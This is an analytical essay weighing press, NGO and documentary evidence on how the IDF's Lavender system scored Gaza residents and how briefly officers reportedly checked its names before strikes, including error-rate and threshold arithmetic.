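| The IDF executed its actions in line with its directives (December 2024) | Practice | No, if the directives already required an independent examination |
| The IDF is "currently unaware" of units that treated a listing as enough (January 2025) | What the IDF knows | Yes |
| AI has never independently selected targets (October 2026) | Practice | Yes, because a human approved each name, however quickly |

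Only the December 2024 statement really conflicts with B.'s description of his work, and it is a general sentence about everything the IDF did after 7 October. The IDF's denial that it uses software to predict who is a terrorist contradicts the officers' account of what Lavender is, but not their account of how long anyone spent checking its results.

The IDF has denied other claims more directly. It said that it had never planned, approved or carried out a strike in which it expected anything close to 500 civilian deaths. In January 2025 it said that it had never authorised an attack solely on one Hamas commander when it expected to endanger more than 100 people. It has not published a similarly direct statement that its officers did not approve names after twenty seconds, or that they always read the intelligence first.

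This silence is not an admission, because headquarters cannot easily be certain that nobody in a large organisation ever rushed through a list, while senior officers would remember a strike as rare as one with 500 expected deaths. Still, the IDF should be able to find out whether it gave the general permission that the officers described, and a plain denial would have been more useful than another summary of the procedure.

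The IDF has not said how long an identity check normally takes, or how long it took in October 2023. It acknowledged to The Jerusalem Post that people make more mistakes in complex operations when they have less time to understand the situation, but the example was the rescue of the hostage Noa Argamani in June 2024, not an analyst's work.

In its replies, the IDF neither confirms nor disputes the officers' claim that its staff tested a sample of Lavender's names for accuracy, and it offers no other results. It says it regularly updates the database and verifies the data, but doesn't say how or how many errors it finds. Sylvia wrote for RUSI that he had seen no sign that the IDF had a process for correcting the model while using it.

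The IDF has published only its own summary of the operating procedure, and the full text would answer some of these questions. The summary describes the rules in force when the IDF wrote it, and the IDF says it revises its intelligence procedures as needed, partly in response to lessons from the war. When the IDF called reliance on Lavender alone a breach of protocol, it implied that the rule already applied in the first weeks of the war, but it has not said so outright or said whether any temporary instruction relaxed the rule.

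The text might also help to establish what role B. played. The procedure requires both an analyst and an approving officer, and B. was a senior officer. If an analyst had already studied each man's file, B.'s twenty seconds might have been a hasty second approval rather than the whole identity check. That explanation would be the most favourable to the IDF, but the IDF has not offered it. Little in the officers' accounts supports it either, since the officers mentioned no analyst who had examined the intelligence first.

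## Whether Lavender is a target list or a database

How much B.'s twenty-second check mattered depends on whether anyone had already assessed the man. If an analyst had listened to his calls in 2022 and concluded that he served in a Hamas battalion, and Lavender only stored that conclusion, B. was glancing at a colleague's finished work. But if software put the man forward because his phone habits resembled those of known militants, B.'s check was the only human judgement on whether he was a militant.

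### A score from 1 to 100

According to the officers' account in +972 Magazine, Lavender rates people from 1 to 100 using mass surveillance of most of Gaza's 2.3 million residents. The army gave it data on known members of Hamas and Islamic Jihad. The software learned which characteristics, or "features", these people had in common, then searched for them in everyone else. A person with several of these features gets a high rating.

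Three people familiar with the system gave The Washington Post much the same description eight months later. They said a score could rise if someone shared a WhatsApp group with a known militant, often changed address and phone number, or appeared by name in Hamas files. The first two examples were already in +972's article, so the three may have been repeating what they had read. The third was new, and it is much better evidence of membership than a change of phone, which is common in a war. A high score could therefore rest on strong or weak evidence, and someone who saw only the score could not tell which.

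Human Rights Watch identifies the technique as positive-unlabelled learning. The engineers have one list of people they are confident about and a far larger group they know little about, which contains civilians as well as undiscovered members. The software learns what distinguishes the list from the rest. In the standard version, it directly estimates only the chance that someone with certain features is already on the list. Engineers then have to convert this:

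chance of being a member = chance of being on the list ÷ share of all members who are on the list

A result of 0.4 becomes 0.8 if the list contains half of all members, or 0.6 if it contains two-thirds. The true share is unknown because nobody has counted the undiscovered members. The formula also assumes that the known members are typical, which is doubtful because Israel had not routinely tracked junior ones. A rating of 80 may not mean an 80 percent chance of membership, though Unit 8200 has not published its method.

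Human Rights Watch says the process relies largely on "unsubstantiated guesswork". That seems a little strong, because an army can test scores against people whose status it knows, and the officers say the Israeli military checked a sample. But even a well-tested score only estimates how often people with similar features turn out to be militants, and doesn't establish whether a particular man is one.

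### The colonel's lecture and the commander's book

Some of the evidence for scoring comes from a conference talk rather than anonymous sources. In February 2023, eight months before the war, the head of Unit 8200's data science and AI centre spoke at Tel Aviv University's AI Week as "Col. Yoav". Israeli media covered the talk as a success story.

According to The Jerusalem Post's *IDF Unit 8200 commander reveals cyber use to target Hamas commander*, the commander said his unit started with "original subgroups", presumably of known militants, and identified their close circle of contacts. It then calculated the relevant features, ranked the results and determined thresholds. Intelligence officers gave feedback to improve the algorithm, and classified platforms helped locate the targets. In Israel Defense's *IDF used artificial intelligence to expose Hamas commanders, says top IDF commander*,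 he describes "a system that knows how to locate dangerous people" from a list of people the army had already incriminated. He said it took seconds to do what had once taken hundreds of investigators several weeks.

This closely matches what the six officers described a year later. +972 Magazine also obtained the slides, which show the machine rating other Palestinians by how similar they are to Hamas operatives.

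The colonel does not use the name Lavender in any of the published extracts. Human Rights Watch believes he was describing either Lavender or another tool built on the same technology. He was also talking about a much smaller operation. He said the new methods helped to produce 200 new targets in ten days during the May 2021 war. He did not say how many were people, but at twenty a day, analysts could have studied each one at length. He stressed that "people of flesh and blood take the decisions". Their feedback was part of the design, but the short check would have provided very little.

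Yossi Sariel, who took command of Unit 8200 in February 2021, had already argued for such a system in *The Human-Machine Team*, a book published that year under the pen name Brigadier General Y.S. He called humans a "bottleneck" in finding and approving targets, and gave a short guide to building a "target machine" that would use photographs, phone contacts, social media connections and battlefield information. People would choose the features at first, and the machine would later find more by itself. Sariel thought armies could create tens of thousands of targets this way, while humans still decided whether to attack them.

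The book is weaker evidence than the lecture. Sariel wrote it before he took command, during a sabbatical at a Pentagon-funded university in Washington, and it does not name Lavender. It shows what he wanted to build, which may differ from what Unit 8200 built. Still, The Washington Post dates Lavender's development to 2020, the year the army chose him to lead the unit, and the examples in his book closely resemble the features its sources described.

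### Phone numbers and addresses

The IDF describes Lavender as a "general-purpose database" built on analysts' earlier work, and says it generates no intelligence that an analyst could not otherwise access.

The best outside support for the database description comes from Kingsley. Sixteen soldiers and officials, more than described the scoring to +972 Magazine and The Washington Post combined, told him and his colleagues that Israel had long kept databases of suspected militants' phone numbers and home addresses, one of them code-named Lavender. Kingsley does not mention a score, and in his account officers used artificial intelligence at a later stage, through other systems, to work out where the militants were when there were too many calls to follow by hand.

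He also does not report anyone denying that there was one. The sixteen were describing a group of databases, and it isn't clear how many of these people had used Lavender or knew how names got into it. Six officers also said the databases were sometimes out of date, so an entry based on real human work could still be wrong by the time someone acted on it.

Michael Schmitt, who co-wrote the 2015 study of Israel's target bank, sets out the database view most fully in the Lieber Institute's *The Gospel, Lavender, and the Law of Armed Conflict* (2024). He imagines an analyst who has an intercepted call about a coming rocket attack, made from a suspect's phone. The analyst looks the man up in Lavender and gets all the data the army has on him. In this example the analyst uses Lavender to investigate an existing suspicion, whereas in the officers' account the suspicion comes from Lavender. Schmitt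 says he has no first-hand knowledge of how the IDF uses the tool, so his example helps explain the IDF's position but does little to confirm it.

Even if the IDF's description is right, it does little to justify the short check. If Lavender is not a list of confirmed operatives, a man's listing would mean only that the army had some intelligence connecting him to an armed group. An officer who approved him as a target after twenty seconds would have been relying on other people's information, without an analyst necessarily having concluded that the man was a member.

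### A database with a score in it

Lavender could easily be both a target list and a database. A bank's customer records contain addresses, incomes and repayments, and often a credit score that software has calculated from them. It would be accurate to call these records a customer database or to say they predict who will default. Lavender might have a row for each person, with columns for his phone number, address and intelligence reports, and one more for a score. An analyst who looks up a name would be using it as a database, while an officer who sorts everyone by score and takes the people above a certain number would be using it as a target list.

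Several accounts combine the two descriptions. The Washington Post describes the scores and a "Lavender database" with images of Hamas members that soldiers compared with photographs of people in their homes. The Guardian's report, in an extract on the website of the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, says Lavender "created a database" of tens of thousands of people. A separate post from the Lieber Institute, which draws on media reports, says it provides scores as well as phone numbers and addresses. Different units may have seen different parts of the same system, so a soldier who received only names and numbers could honestly call it a database even if a model had chosen the names.

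The two sides disagree more sharply about whose records Lavender contains. The IDF mentions only operatives of terrorist organisations, while the officers say it covers almost everyone in Gaza. Analysts cannot have written assessments of two million people, so if the officers are right, software must have done most of the sorting. Lavender also could not have identified tens of thousands of junior operatives from existing files if Israel had no files on them. Kingsley's description of lists of suspected militants fits the IDF's version better.

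Christopher Elliott, a war crimes researcher, argued on Opinio Juris that the IDF was describing what Lavender was designed to do and the officers were describing how they used it. This is plausible, and it explains how a research aid could turn into a list for approval. But Elliott goes too far when he says both sides agree on what the tool does. He assumes it sorts Palestinians into likely members and others by attributes that people chose in advance. The IDF has not accepted that it sorts people this way, and the colonel described software that learned from examples.

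A combined system would also have let officers do more than the short check. The Washington Post reported that an analyst could double-click on a prediction to see the information behind it. If B. had this function, he could have seen at least some of the reasons for a man's score, but he said nobody required him to look.

### The denial and the lecture

In April 2024, the IDF denied using AI that "identifies terrorist operatives or tries to predict whether a person is a terrorist". That denial is hard to reconcile with a lecture fourteen months earlier, where a colonel, as quoted by Human Rights Watch, said that his system was "for finding new terrorists".

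The IDF might have stopped using the system in between, but it has never said so. Or the colonel might have meant a tool other than Lavender. Lavender could then still be a plain database, but the denial would be wrong, because it covers any AI system the IDF uses for this purpose.

The IDF may also have been using "predict" and "identify" in a narrow sense. Schmitt writes that Lavender has no "predictive" function because it does not anticipate who might become a member. But the officers described software that estimates whether someone is already a member, not whether they will become one, and the IDF's denial is also about whether a person "is" a terrorist. A narrow meaning of "identify" would explain the denial better. If only an analyst can formally identify someone, then software that ranks two million people by suspicion does not identify anyone, which fits the colonel's statement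 that humans made the decisions. This would make half of the denial technically defensible, but most readers would not understand it that way.

The current version of the IDF's longer paper denies that the tools select targets autonomously. It does not repeat the denial about prediction, which is a different claim and harder to defend. The IDF acknowledges that the Gospel points analysts to suspicious buildings, but has not said that any of its software does the same for people. Given the lecture and the two sets of interviews, Lavender or a closely related system very likely did score people. "Simply a database" may accurately describe where the information is stored, but it leaves out the function that matters most for the short check.

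### Moving the threshold

A score marks a person only if it meets a threshold that someone has set. Human Rights Watch, relying on press reports, says that officers set this threshold, but no published account gives its value.

Suppose 10,000 people in Gaza score 90 or above and another 27,000 score in the 70s or 80s (these figures are invented). Lowering the threshold from 90 to 70 would raise the number of people marked from 10,000 to 37,000, even if the army had learned nothing new about the extra 27,000. Each of them looks less like a known militant than everyone who was on the list before, so a careful identity check becomes more important as the threshold falls.

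B. said the army lowered the threshold on days when it was short of targets. If so, a man whose score had been too low one day could become a target the next.

B. described a broader definition of a Hamas operative that included police and civil defence workers. This probably differed from lowering the threshold, which takes in more people from the same ranking, because a new definition can change the ranking itself. A policeman might score low as a likely fighter but high as a likely member of Hamas in a broader sense, so raising the threshold again might not remove him. A source who had worked with the team that trained Lavender said the team had used the term "Hamas operative" loosely in the training data, so some of this breadth may have been there from the start.

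The peak of 37,000 is close to Schmitt's estimate that Hamas's armed wing had 30,000 to 40,000 members when the war began, with a few thousand more in Islamic Jihad. The army may have chosen a threshold to produce about as many names as it expected, though a list of that length could still include people who weren't members. A database of known members might also be about this size. But B. said the numbers changed all the time, which is easier to explain if officers were moving a threshold or a definition than if analysts were gradually adding files.

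## How common the short check was and how long it lasted

B.'s account is evidence only of how he himself worked. In the last week of December 2024, two American newspapers published investigations into how the IDF had chosen its targets, based partly on interviews with people who had done the checking. Some of them had checked far more thoroughly than B., while others had seen colleagues check even less.

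### Different units, different standards

Kingsley and his colleagues interviewed more than 100 soldiers and officials for The New York Times, and at least eight officers among them said that the amount of verification varied by unit.

The strictest officers would confirm a man as a militant only if they overheard him talking about his part in Hamas's armed wing. They might have to listen to many calls before they heard this, and they must have accepted that they would miss militants who never mentioned their unit on the phone.

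At the other extreme, three officers said that some units treated a man as a confirmed militant simply because Lavender listed him. Taken literally, this means those units checked less than B. did, since they didn't have to listen to the man's voice. But the three may have been describing B.'s method and leaving out the voice check, which gave an officer almost no evidence of whether the man was a militant.

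The common method of listening for a wanted militant in flagged calls fell somewhere between the two. B. also listened to voices, so officers in different units may have been doing much the same thing to answer different questions. An officer can tell within a few seconds whether a speaker is a man, but has to know something about him to tell whether he is the man the army wants. Finding out whether he belongs to an armed group could take days of listening to calls.

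Some units used software to transcribe and translate the calls, so the person deciding could read them instead of listening. The Washington Post reported that an internal audit had found inaccuracies in some of the IDF's tools for processing Arabic, which failed to recognize important slang. If the transcription software had the same weakness, a soldier could spend much longer on a name than B. did and still misread the evidence.

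These differences are easier to understand if the general permission allowed officers to adopt Lavender's lists but did not require them to. Officers no longer had to read the intelligence behind a name, but a commander could still insist on it. A dozen officers told Kingsley that some of their colleagues grew laxer about the rules after 7 October, though certain commanders still worked to uphold them. Five senior officers each described the general mood as "harbu darbu", a slang expression that means attacking an enemy without restraint. Abraham had also heard from junior officers who checked a little more than their orders required.

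A few witnesses are enough to show that units differed, even if none of them is typical. Establishing how many units worked like B.'s and how many waited for an admission would take far more evidence, and Kingsley's account doesn't include a count.

### Half the work, then all of it

Dwoskin (2024), in *Israel Built An ‘AI Factory’ For War. It Unleashed It In Gaza*, drew on documents and on interviews with more than a dozen people familiar with the IDF's systems. About 300 soldiers worked around the clock in what The Washington Post calls the target factory. Many of the analysts there had to vet suggestions from the Gospel and Lavender, which could take from three minutes to five hours.

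Even the low end of this range, three minutes, is nine times as long as B.'s twenty seconds, so the range doesn't confirm his figure. It doesn't rule his figure out, though, because it covers buildings as well as people and may include the time needed to open a file and record a decision. It also gives little indication of how long a typical check took. A hundred analysts working around the clock could have vetted 37,000 names in under a day at three minutes each, but would have needed about eleven weeks at five hours each.

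Two people said that analysts originally needed two pieces of "human-derived intelligence" to validate a prediction from Lavender, and that the IDF reduced this to one at the start of the war. The newspaper does not define the term, which presumably means information gathered or interpreted by a person, such as an informant's report, rather than another program's output. This may be a version of the older rule that everything in the target bank needed two independent sources, or it may be a separate rule for Lavender. In either case, it would be odd for the IDF to have a rule for validating Lavender's predictions if Lavender did not make any.

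Another person said that at certain times the only corroboration required was that the target was male. This is the best support for B. outside Abraham's own reporting, because it matches the most unusual detail of B.'s account. Someone complaining generally about carelessness would more likely say that nobody checked anything.

One intelligence officer told the newspaper that in some cases soldiers in the Gaza division attacked people without corroborating Lavender's predictions at all. He said the soldiers were poorly trained in using the technology. The Gaza division is responsible for the border with the territory, and Hamas had stormed its headquarters on 7 October, so standards there may have been among the lowest. Other formations may not have worked the same way.

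The person who described the male-only rule also said that at the beginning of the war the army "cut the work in half", which this person considered acceptable in wartime, and "then they sometimes cut all the work". Halving the work fits the change from two pieces of intelligence to one, and cutting all of it fits the short check. The word "sometimes" suggests that the short check was never universal. B. described a similar progression in his own unit.

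The different accounts give a wide range of requirements:

| What an officer needed before treating someone as a militant | Who described it |
|---|---|
| To overhear the man talking about his part in the armed wing | Some officers, to Kingsley |
| Two pieces of human-derived intelligence supporting Lavender's prediction | Two people, to The Washington Post, about the rule before the war |
| One such piece | The same two people, about the rule from the outset of the war |
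| To judge from his calls that he was a wanted militant | Soldiers and officials, to Kingsley, no number given |
| To establish that the target was male | B. and other sources, to +972 Magazine; one person, to The Washington Post |
| Nothing beyond Lavender's listing or prediction | Three officers, to Kingsley; one, to The Washington Post |

The IDF says that relying on Lavender alone would have broken its rules, but the interviewees mostly described the looser requirements as something the army allowed. The person who described the male-only rule said this was the corroboration "required", which implies that someone with authority had set it.

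Even an elaborate check could confirm who someone was without establishing that he belonged in the Lavender database. The intelligence officer said that soldiers obtained photographs of people in their homes and used facial recognition to compare them with pictures of Hamas members in the database. The matches seemed accurate, but some soldiers worried that nobody was confirming whether the people were still active members.

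### What *NAZA* adds

Abraham directed *NAZA* with Rachel Szor, an Israeli film-maker who had worked with him on the Oscar-winning *No Other Land*. Tahir (2026) reports in *Inside the killing machine* that the two interviewed more than 100 confidential sources over three years. The 24 who appear on screen talk at night on rooftops in Tel Aviv, with their faces and voices disguised.

The National's *Naza review* (2026) describes a man who helped to develop Lavender. He admits he felt "uncomfortable" and adds that someone else would have done the work if he hadn't. Ara's *The horror of the Gaza genocide shakes Venice* (2026) cites another soldier, who describes a list of 60,000 to 70,000 phones supposedly linked to Hamas. A third says the goal is "quantity, not quality".

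The number of phones is nearly twice the 37,000 people in the 2024 article, but both figures could be correct. A man may have more than one phone, and the length of the list depended on the threshold and on the definition of a Hamas operative. If the higher figure came from a later or broader version of the list, officers would have had more names to check.

The two reviews and Tahir's longer article don't mention twenty seconds or any other length of time spent on a name. Most of what the film's witnesses add about checking is indirect.

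One officer says the IDF bombed the house of an 80-year-old woman, with her family inside, after Lavender flagged her. He says the mistake troubled the intelligence community "on a professional level". The short check existed to catch this kind of error. An officer who listened to the woman's voice for even a few seconds should have realised that the software was wrong.

Perhaps nobody listened, or the officer heard a male relative using her phone, or the officer heard a woman and approved the name anyway. Tahir gives no date or unit, and the man who told the story may have heard it from someone else. If the story is accurate, it seems most likely that somebody skipped even the short check, as soldiers in the Gaza division reportedly did. Colleagues were troubled by it, which suggests they didn't regard it as normal.

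Abraham and Szor write in +972 Magazine that another officer in the film was aware of hundreds of cases in which a family was going about its normal life, with a television on or a baby crying, and that he then gave the clearance to bomb. He had clearly spent a lot of time listening, presumably to find out who was at home. An officer could therefore spend an hour on a house but less than a minute checking whether the man in it was a militant, so the total time the IDF spent on a target is not a good way to judge the identity check.

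The film is poor evidence of how common the short check was. Abraham and Szor write that it focuses on orders, policies and patterns of operation, not on deviations from them, and fewer than a quarter of the people they interviewed appear in it. The film could therefore have left out a unit that read every file carefully.

The military official who criticised *NAZA* to i24NEWS said that in the second of the IDF's seven stages, a separate intelligence officer verifies the analysts' material and decides whether to designate it for targeting. On his account, the film's witnesses worked only in the first stage, so they would not have known how long that officer took. This might explain why so little about verification has come out of the film, but it does not establish what happened in units where, as three officers told Kingsley, a listing was enough.

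Most other testimony since 2024 is about different kinds of target. For +972 Magazine's *Bomb the area, gas the tunnels*, reporters interviewed 15 officers from Military Intelligence and the Shin Bet, Israel's internal security service, about strikes on Hamas commanders hiding underground. The IDF knew which commanders it wanted to kill but not exactly where they were, whereas with junior operatives it often had an address and a phone number but was unsure who the man was.

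### Dating the short check

The sources give several dates for changes that affected the short check, and they don't fit together easily:

| Date | What happened | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 7 October 2023 | Officers may bomb junior operatives at home | Kingsley |
| "Outset of the war" | One piece of supporting intelligence is enough instead of two | The Washington Post |
| About 21 October | Officers may adopt Lavender's lists without reading the intelligence | +972 Magazine, citing "the sources" |
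| Between about 14 and 21 October | Mass strikes on junior operatives end | E., to +972 Magazine |
| 5 November | Officers need special permission to endanger more than ten civilians when striking a junior operative who poses no imminent threat | Kingsley |

E. told +972 Magazine that the massive bombing of junior operatives lasted only the first week or two of the war, and that the army stopped mainly to avoid wasting bombs. Another source said the army used Lavender most widely some weeks later. If E. is right, the army gave its general permission at about the time it stopped bombing junior operatives on that scale.

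Mass strikes could have come before the short check, because the order of 7 October allowed officers to bomb junior operatives at home from the first day. Lavender was still an auxiliary tool at that point, and B. says he and his colleagues were checking its results for mistakes. If the strikes really ended after two weeks, most of them would have followed this longer check, and strikes approved with the short check would have killed far fewer people than readers of the 2024 article might assume.

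B. remembered the civilian limit dropping from fifteen to five after the first week and later rising again, which could explain why E.'s account differs from the others. E. could have seen the strikes stop in the second week and assumed they were over for good. Officers who stayed longer or served elsewhere would have seen them resume, by then with the short check in use.

Kingsley reports no such drop in October. He says the IDF had four levels of risk, allowing zero, up to five, up to ten or up to twenty civilian deaths, and that the highest became the standard on 7 October. B.'s limit of five matches one of these levels, but his limit of fifteen doesn't match any. A local commander could have set a lower limit than the order allowed, so B. may well be right about his own unit. But the reconciliation depends on numbers he was recalling months later.

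E. may also have been counting from the general permission instead of the start of the war, though +972 Magazine's wording doesn't support this. Two weeks from the permission would be about 4 November, the day before the IDF tightened its rules for strikes on junior operatives, but with so many approximate dates, such a close match could easily be a coincidence.

Kingsley reported that Israel began to conserve ammunition in November. Two officers said the air force had by then dropped so many one-ton bombs that it was short of the guidance kits that make them precise. E. was probably right that the army wanted to save bombs, but it seems to have started doing so a few weeks later than he remembered, at least across the air force as a whole.

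The bombing didn't slow after two weeks. Israel fired nearly 30,000 munitions into Gaza in the first seven weeks, more than in the next eight months combined. The average fell from about 600 a day until late November to fewer than 125 a day afterwards. Many of the munitions hit tunnels, launchers and other objects, so the totals don't show how many junior operatives the IDF attacked. But they suggest that the short check mattered much less after November, even if some units kept using it, because the IDF was carrying out far fewer strikes of any kind.

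No published account gives a date when the IDF withdrew the general permission. The tighter rules of November 2023 and January 2024 limited how many civilians a strike could endanger. An officer could still have approved a name in twenty seconds under those rules, though fewer names would have led to a bombing.

Sources told +972 Magazine that by April 2024 the army was no longer producing junior targets in bulk for strikes on homes, partly because of American pressure. The practice in its original form had therefore probably ended by then. This roughly fits Abraham's later statement that the male-only check was in force for "many months", although he gave no dates. Ara's reviewer writes as if the IDF were still ordering attacks in 2026 on the smallest clue from the software, but does not attribute this to any of the soldiers.

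The short check probably came into wide use around 21 October 2023 and lasted at least several weeks in some units, possibly until the following spring. The sources disagree too much to give more precise dates, though they may all be right about different units.

### How many witnesses there are

The 2024 article, the two newspaper investigations and the film may draw on some of the same people, so they may not be four independent confirmations.

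This is close to certain for the film. Abraham and Szor write in +972 Magazine that they published some of its testimony almost immediately, in articles for that magazine, Local Call and the Guardian. A review in the film magazine Little White Lies says the directors' written work over the past three years has also appeared in The New York Times. The reviewer doesn't say which articles she means, so this is weak evidence linking the directors to Kingsley's investigation, but the newspaper and the film may have had some contacts in common.

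Most of the two newspapers' interviewees were anonymous, so outsiders cannot tell whether any had already talked to Abraham. Few intelligence officers will risk prison to talk to a journalist, and those who have done so may be willing to talk to another.

The central claim, that some officers approved people without examining any intelligence about them, comes from between three and eleven separate witnesses. Three officers told Kingsley that a listing in Lavender was enough. Everyone who described something similar to Abraham or The Washington Post could be one of those three. If nobody talked to more than one outlet and all six of Abraham's officers described the practice, those six and the Post's two witnesses bring the total to eleven. These figures leave out the film and the junior officers whom Abraham mentioned in interviews, because nobody has published enough detail to count them.

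Later witnesses may also have read Abraham's article, which was eight months old by December 2024 and which Kingsley refers to. Officers who remembered a confused few weeks might have found its explanation convincing and repeated parts of it as if from their own experience. Articles that only summarise an investigation add no witnesses. Reuters' *Israeli military loosened rules of engagement at start of Gaza war* (2024), for example, reports what The New York Times found.

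Both newspapers, however, obtained details that an officer repeating the 2024 article would probably not have given. The Washington Post's interviewees described the change from two pieces of intelligence to one and said the worst practice was in a particular division. Kingsley's interviewees described units that demanded an overheard admission, which makes the IDF look considerably more careful than the article did. The two investigations appeared within days of each other, after what must have been months of work, so neither newspaper can simply have followed the other.

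Complete overlap is therefore unlikely. Some overlap would be unsurprising, and it would matter most for the male-only rule, because only one person outside Abraham's reporting described that rule, and that person could have been one of his sources. B. defended the machine's record, while The Washington Post's source thought the army had gone too far. But B. also had plenty of criticisms of the army, so this slight difference does not rule him out as the Post's source.

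### A few units could account for most of the names

"Common" can mean the share of units that used the short check or the share of names that went through it. These may be very different because most units had much longer lists than the few elite ones.

Suppose there were ten units (all these figures are invented). Seven of them each studied 50 important men closely, and the other three each put 5,000 names through the short check. Those three units would have handled about 98 percent of the names. An inspector who visited units at random would therefore mostly have found careful work, even though almost all the names got only the short check.

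The shares of units that used the short check and of names it covered are unknown. Several witnesses described the loosest checks where the lists were likely to be longest. B. said the short check applied to junior operatives, and the intelligence officer who talked to The Washington Post had seen soldiers in the Gaza division do no check at all. Kingsley found the greatest time pressure in units attached to the infantry divisions. So the short check quite likely covered a larger share of names than of units. But a unit short of time may still have read the intelligence, and some of the officers who waited for an overheard admission may have been under the same pressure.

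This uncertainty affects broader arguments about the war. In *Israel's leaders vowed to wipe out Gaza. AI made it possible*, Ben Daniel (2026) argues that AI gave mass bombardment "the appearance of thousands of legally defensible decisions". The short check could have helped create that appearance, because it put a human approval beside each name with very little human judgement behind it. If a few busy units did most of the approving, thousands of decisions could easily have been made this way, but the argument needs other evidence if only a few rooms with shorter lists used the short check.

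Sylvia wrote for RUSI nearly nine months into the war that outsiders could not fully assess the reported claims without full access to the IDF's systems. Two major investigations have appeared since, and outsiders can now better judge whether the practice existed. Several people, speaking to at least two and probably three separate teams of reporters, have said that some units accepted Lavender's output without examining the intelligence behind it. It would be surprising if they were all wrong. The evidence that other units required much more checking is about as good, and comes partly from the same interviews.

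For the army as a whole, the evidence is much weaker. The testimony doesn't show that most units used the short check, and only B. has put its length at twenty seconds. No one has published how many people the IDF bombed after such a check. The number could be a few hundred or many thousands, depending mostly on what happened in the units with the longest lists between late October and the end of November 2023.

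## Which errors the short check could miss, and whether later steps would catch them

The army based its general permission to adopt Lavender's lists on a test reported by +972 Magazine. Intelligence staff checked a random sample of several hundred marked people by hand and judged 90 percent to be affiliated with Hamas. If the staff were right, about one marked person in ten had no such affiliation, and only the voice check and the later stages could prevent that person from being bombed.

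### What a sample of several hundred can establish

A random sample of this size is a respectable test. Suppose staff checked 300 names and found 270 of them right. The usual formula gives a margin of error of

1.96 × √(0.9 × 0.1 ÷ 300) ≈ 0.034

or about three and a half percentage points, so the true share for the whole list would probably be between 87 and 93 percent. With 800 names the range would narrow only slightly, to between 88 and 92 percent. The army would have gained little by checking thousands more, provided that the names really were random and the staff judged them correctly.

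It's harder to be confident about the staff's judgements, because the article says only that they checked the names "manually". They could not ask the men, so they presumably read intercepted calls and reports that the IDF already had, and Lavender had probably used much of the same material. If a mistake in a file had led the software to mark someone, a person reading that file could easily repeat the mistake and count the name as correct. Staff may also have rejected some real militants who were careful on the phone.

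It is also unclear what the staff were looking for. The article describes a test of affiliation with Hamas, but B. took the result to mean that 10 percent of the people were not in its armed wing. Hamas also ran Gaza's ministries and police, so a clerk could be affiliated with it without belonging to the armed wing. If staff accepted any affiliation, the share who belonged to the armed wing was lower than 90 percent, possibly much lower.

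Even a perfect sample describes the list only as it stood on the day staff drew the sample. B. said the army later attacked people with lower scores when it ran short of targets, and nobody has reported a second sample. Suppose that a list of 10,000 people is 90 percent right, and that officers then lower the threshold and add 27,000 people, of whom 70 percent are right (all these figures are invented). The longer list would contain 9,100 wrong names, about a quarter of the total, but the original sample would have shown an error rate of only 10 percent.

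A broader definition of "operative" can make the software look more accurate. If the army is looking for anyone who works for the Hamas government, rather than only for fighters, a police officer on the list counts as a correct identification instead of a mistake. The army could therefore have measured accuracy of 90 percent or better on a list full of police officers, who B. thought posed no real danger to soldiers.

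One source told +972 Magazine that in wartime Palestinians change phones all the time, lose them, or give them to a friend or a wife. The army could therefore have linked a number to the right man in mid-October and been tracking someone else in November.

### Ten percent of 37,000

Applying the reported 10 percent error rate to the 37,000 people marked gives 3,700 wrongly marked people. This estimate is unreliable because 37,000 was the peak, and the staff may have taken their sample from a shorter or stricter list. The true number could be lower if the staff judged the sample too strictly, or more than twice as high, as in the invented example. The estimate might also leave out cases where Lavender was right about a man but the army followed someone else's phone.

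The staff's 10 percent was the share of marked people who had been marked wrongly. Responsible Statecraft's *Israel using secret AI tech to target Palestinians* calls it a "false positive rate", which in statistics normally means the share of innocent people whom a test wrongly flags. Gaza had roughly 2.26 million residents who were not militants, so a false positive rate of 10 percent would have put about 226,000 of them on the list, six times as many people as Lavender marked in total. If 3,700 of the 37,000 marked people were marked wrongly, the false positive rate would be about 0.16 percent.

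Both numbers can describe the same software. Civilians outnumbered militants so heavily that Lavender could correctly pass over more than 99 percent of civilians, and they could still make up a tenth of its list. An officer who knew that the software was very good at recognising civilians in general would still have known little about whether a particular man on the list was one.

Screen Daily has since reported that a higher figure, a "15% error rate", is described as acceptable in *NAZA*. This need not contradict the sample, since 15 percent sounds like a limit the army would tolerate, while 10 percent was a measurement. Abraham told the magazine that mistakes were not the main issue for him, because the army knowingly killed far more civilians in strikes on its intended targets.

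### What listening for a man's voice removes

Suppose, for illustration, that Lavender marks 1,000 people, that 100 of them are wrongly marked, and that ten of those 100 are women. An officer listens to all 1,000 voices, recognises every woman and removes the ten names. Of the remaining 990, 90 are still wrong, so the error rate has fallen from 10 percent to 9.1 percent. At B.'s pace this takes about five and a half hours, or 33 minutes for each name removed.

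The result depends on how many of the 100 mistakes are women. If 50 were, the officer would leave 50 wrong names among 950, an error rate of 5.3 percent, and the check would look much more useful. But Lavender learned from known members of groups that have no women in their armed wings, so most of the people who resembled them were probably men too. The Guardian, reporting on the same six officers, describes the 37,000 as "Palestinian men". That may be loose wording, but if it is literally true, someone had already taken the women off the list and the check could have removed almost nobody.

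The sources told +972 Magazine that there was no mechanism for detecting when Lavender had marked a civilian man by mistake. If the officer had read the files and recognised even one in three of the wrongly marked men, he would have removed another 30 names.

### Mistakes that sound like a man

B. said that most of the mistakes happened when a militant gave his phone to a son, an older brother or "just a random man", and the army bombed that person at home with his family. B. said this happened often. In such a case, Lavender could have been right about the militant. The officer doing the short check heard the male voice he expected and had no reason to ask whose it was.

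The officers said that Lavender also sometimes flagged residents who had the same name and nickname as an operative. Many Palestinian men go by a nickname taken from their eldest son, so two men called Ahmad who each have an eldest son called Muhammad may both be known as Abu Muhammad.

Other people, including police officers, civil defence workers and militants' relatives, had phone habits like a militant's. A fighter's brother may call him every day and belong to the same family chat groups for reasons unrelated to fighting.

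Some of these mistakes probably began when engineers trained the software. A source who had worked with the data science team said the team trained Lavender on data about employees of the Hamas-run Internal Security Ministry, whom he did not consider militants, and about civil defence workers. He also worried about other civilians, because the software would look for people with similar habits.

Civil defence workers put out fires and dig people out of collapsed buildings. A rescuer's phone might therefore travel to bombed streets at night and exchange many short calls with police and hospitals. An ambulance driver with no connection to Hamas might have the same pattern, so software trained on the rescuer's data could give the driver a high score. The source said that even if one thought civil defence workers deserved to die, the loose training data made Lavender more likely to select civilians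 by mistake.

Even when the facts about a person are clear, it can be hard to decide whether he counts as a Hamas operative. One source asked whether the term covers a man who takes no salary from Hamas but helps it "with all sorts of things", or one who used to belong and has left. Another said Lavender marked some minors because, although operatives were normally over 17, "that was not a condition". Checking for a man's voice would usually not rule out a boy of 16.

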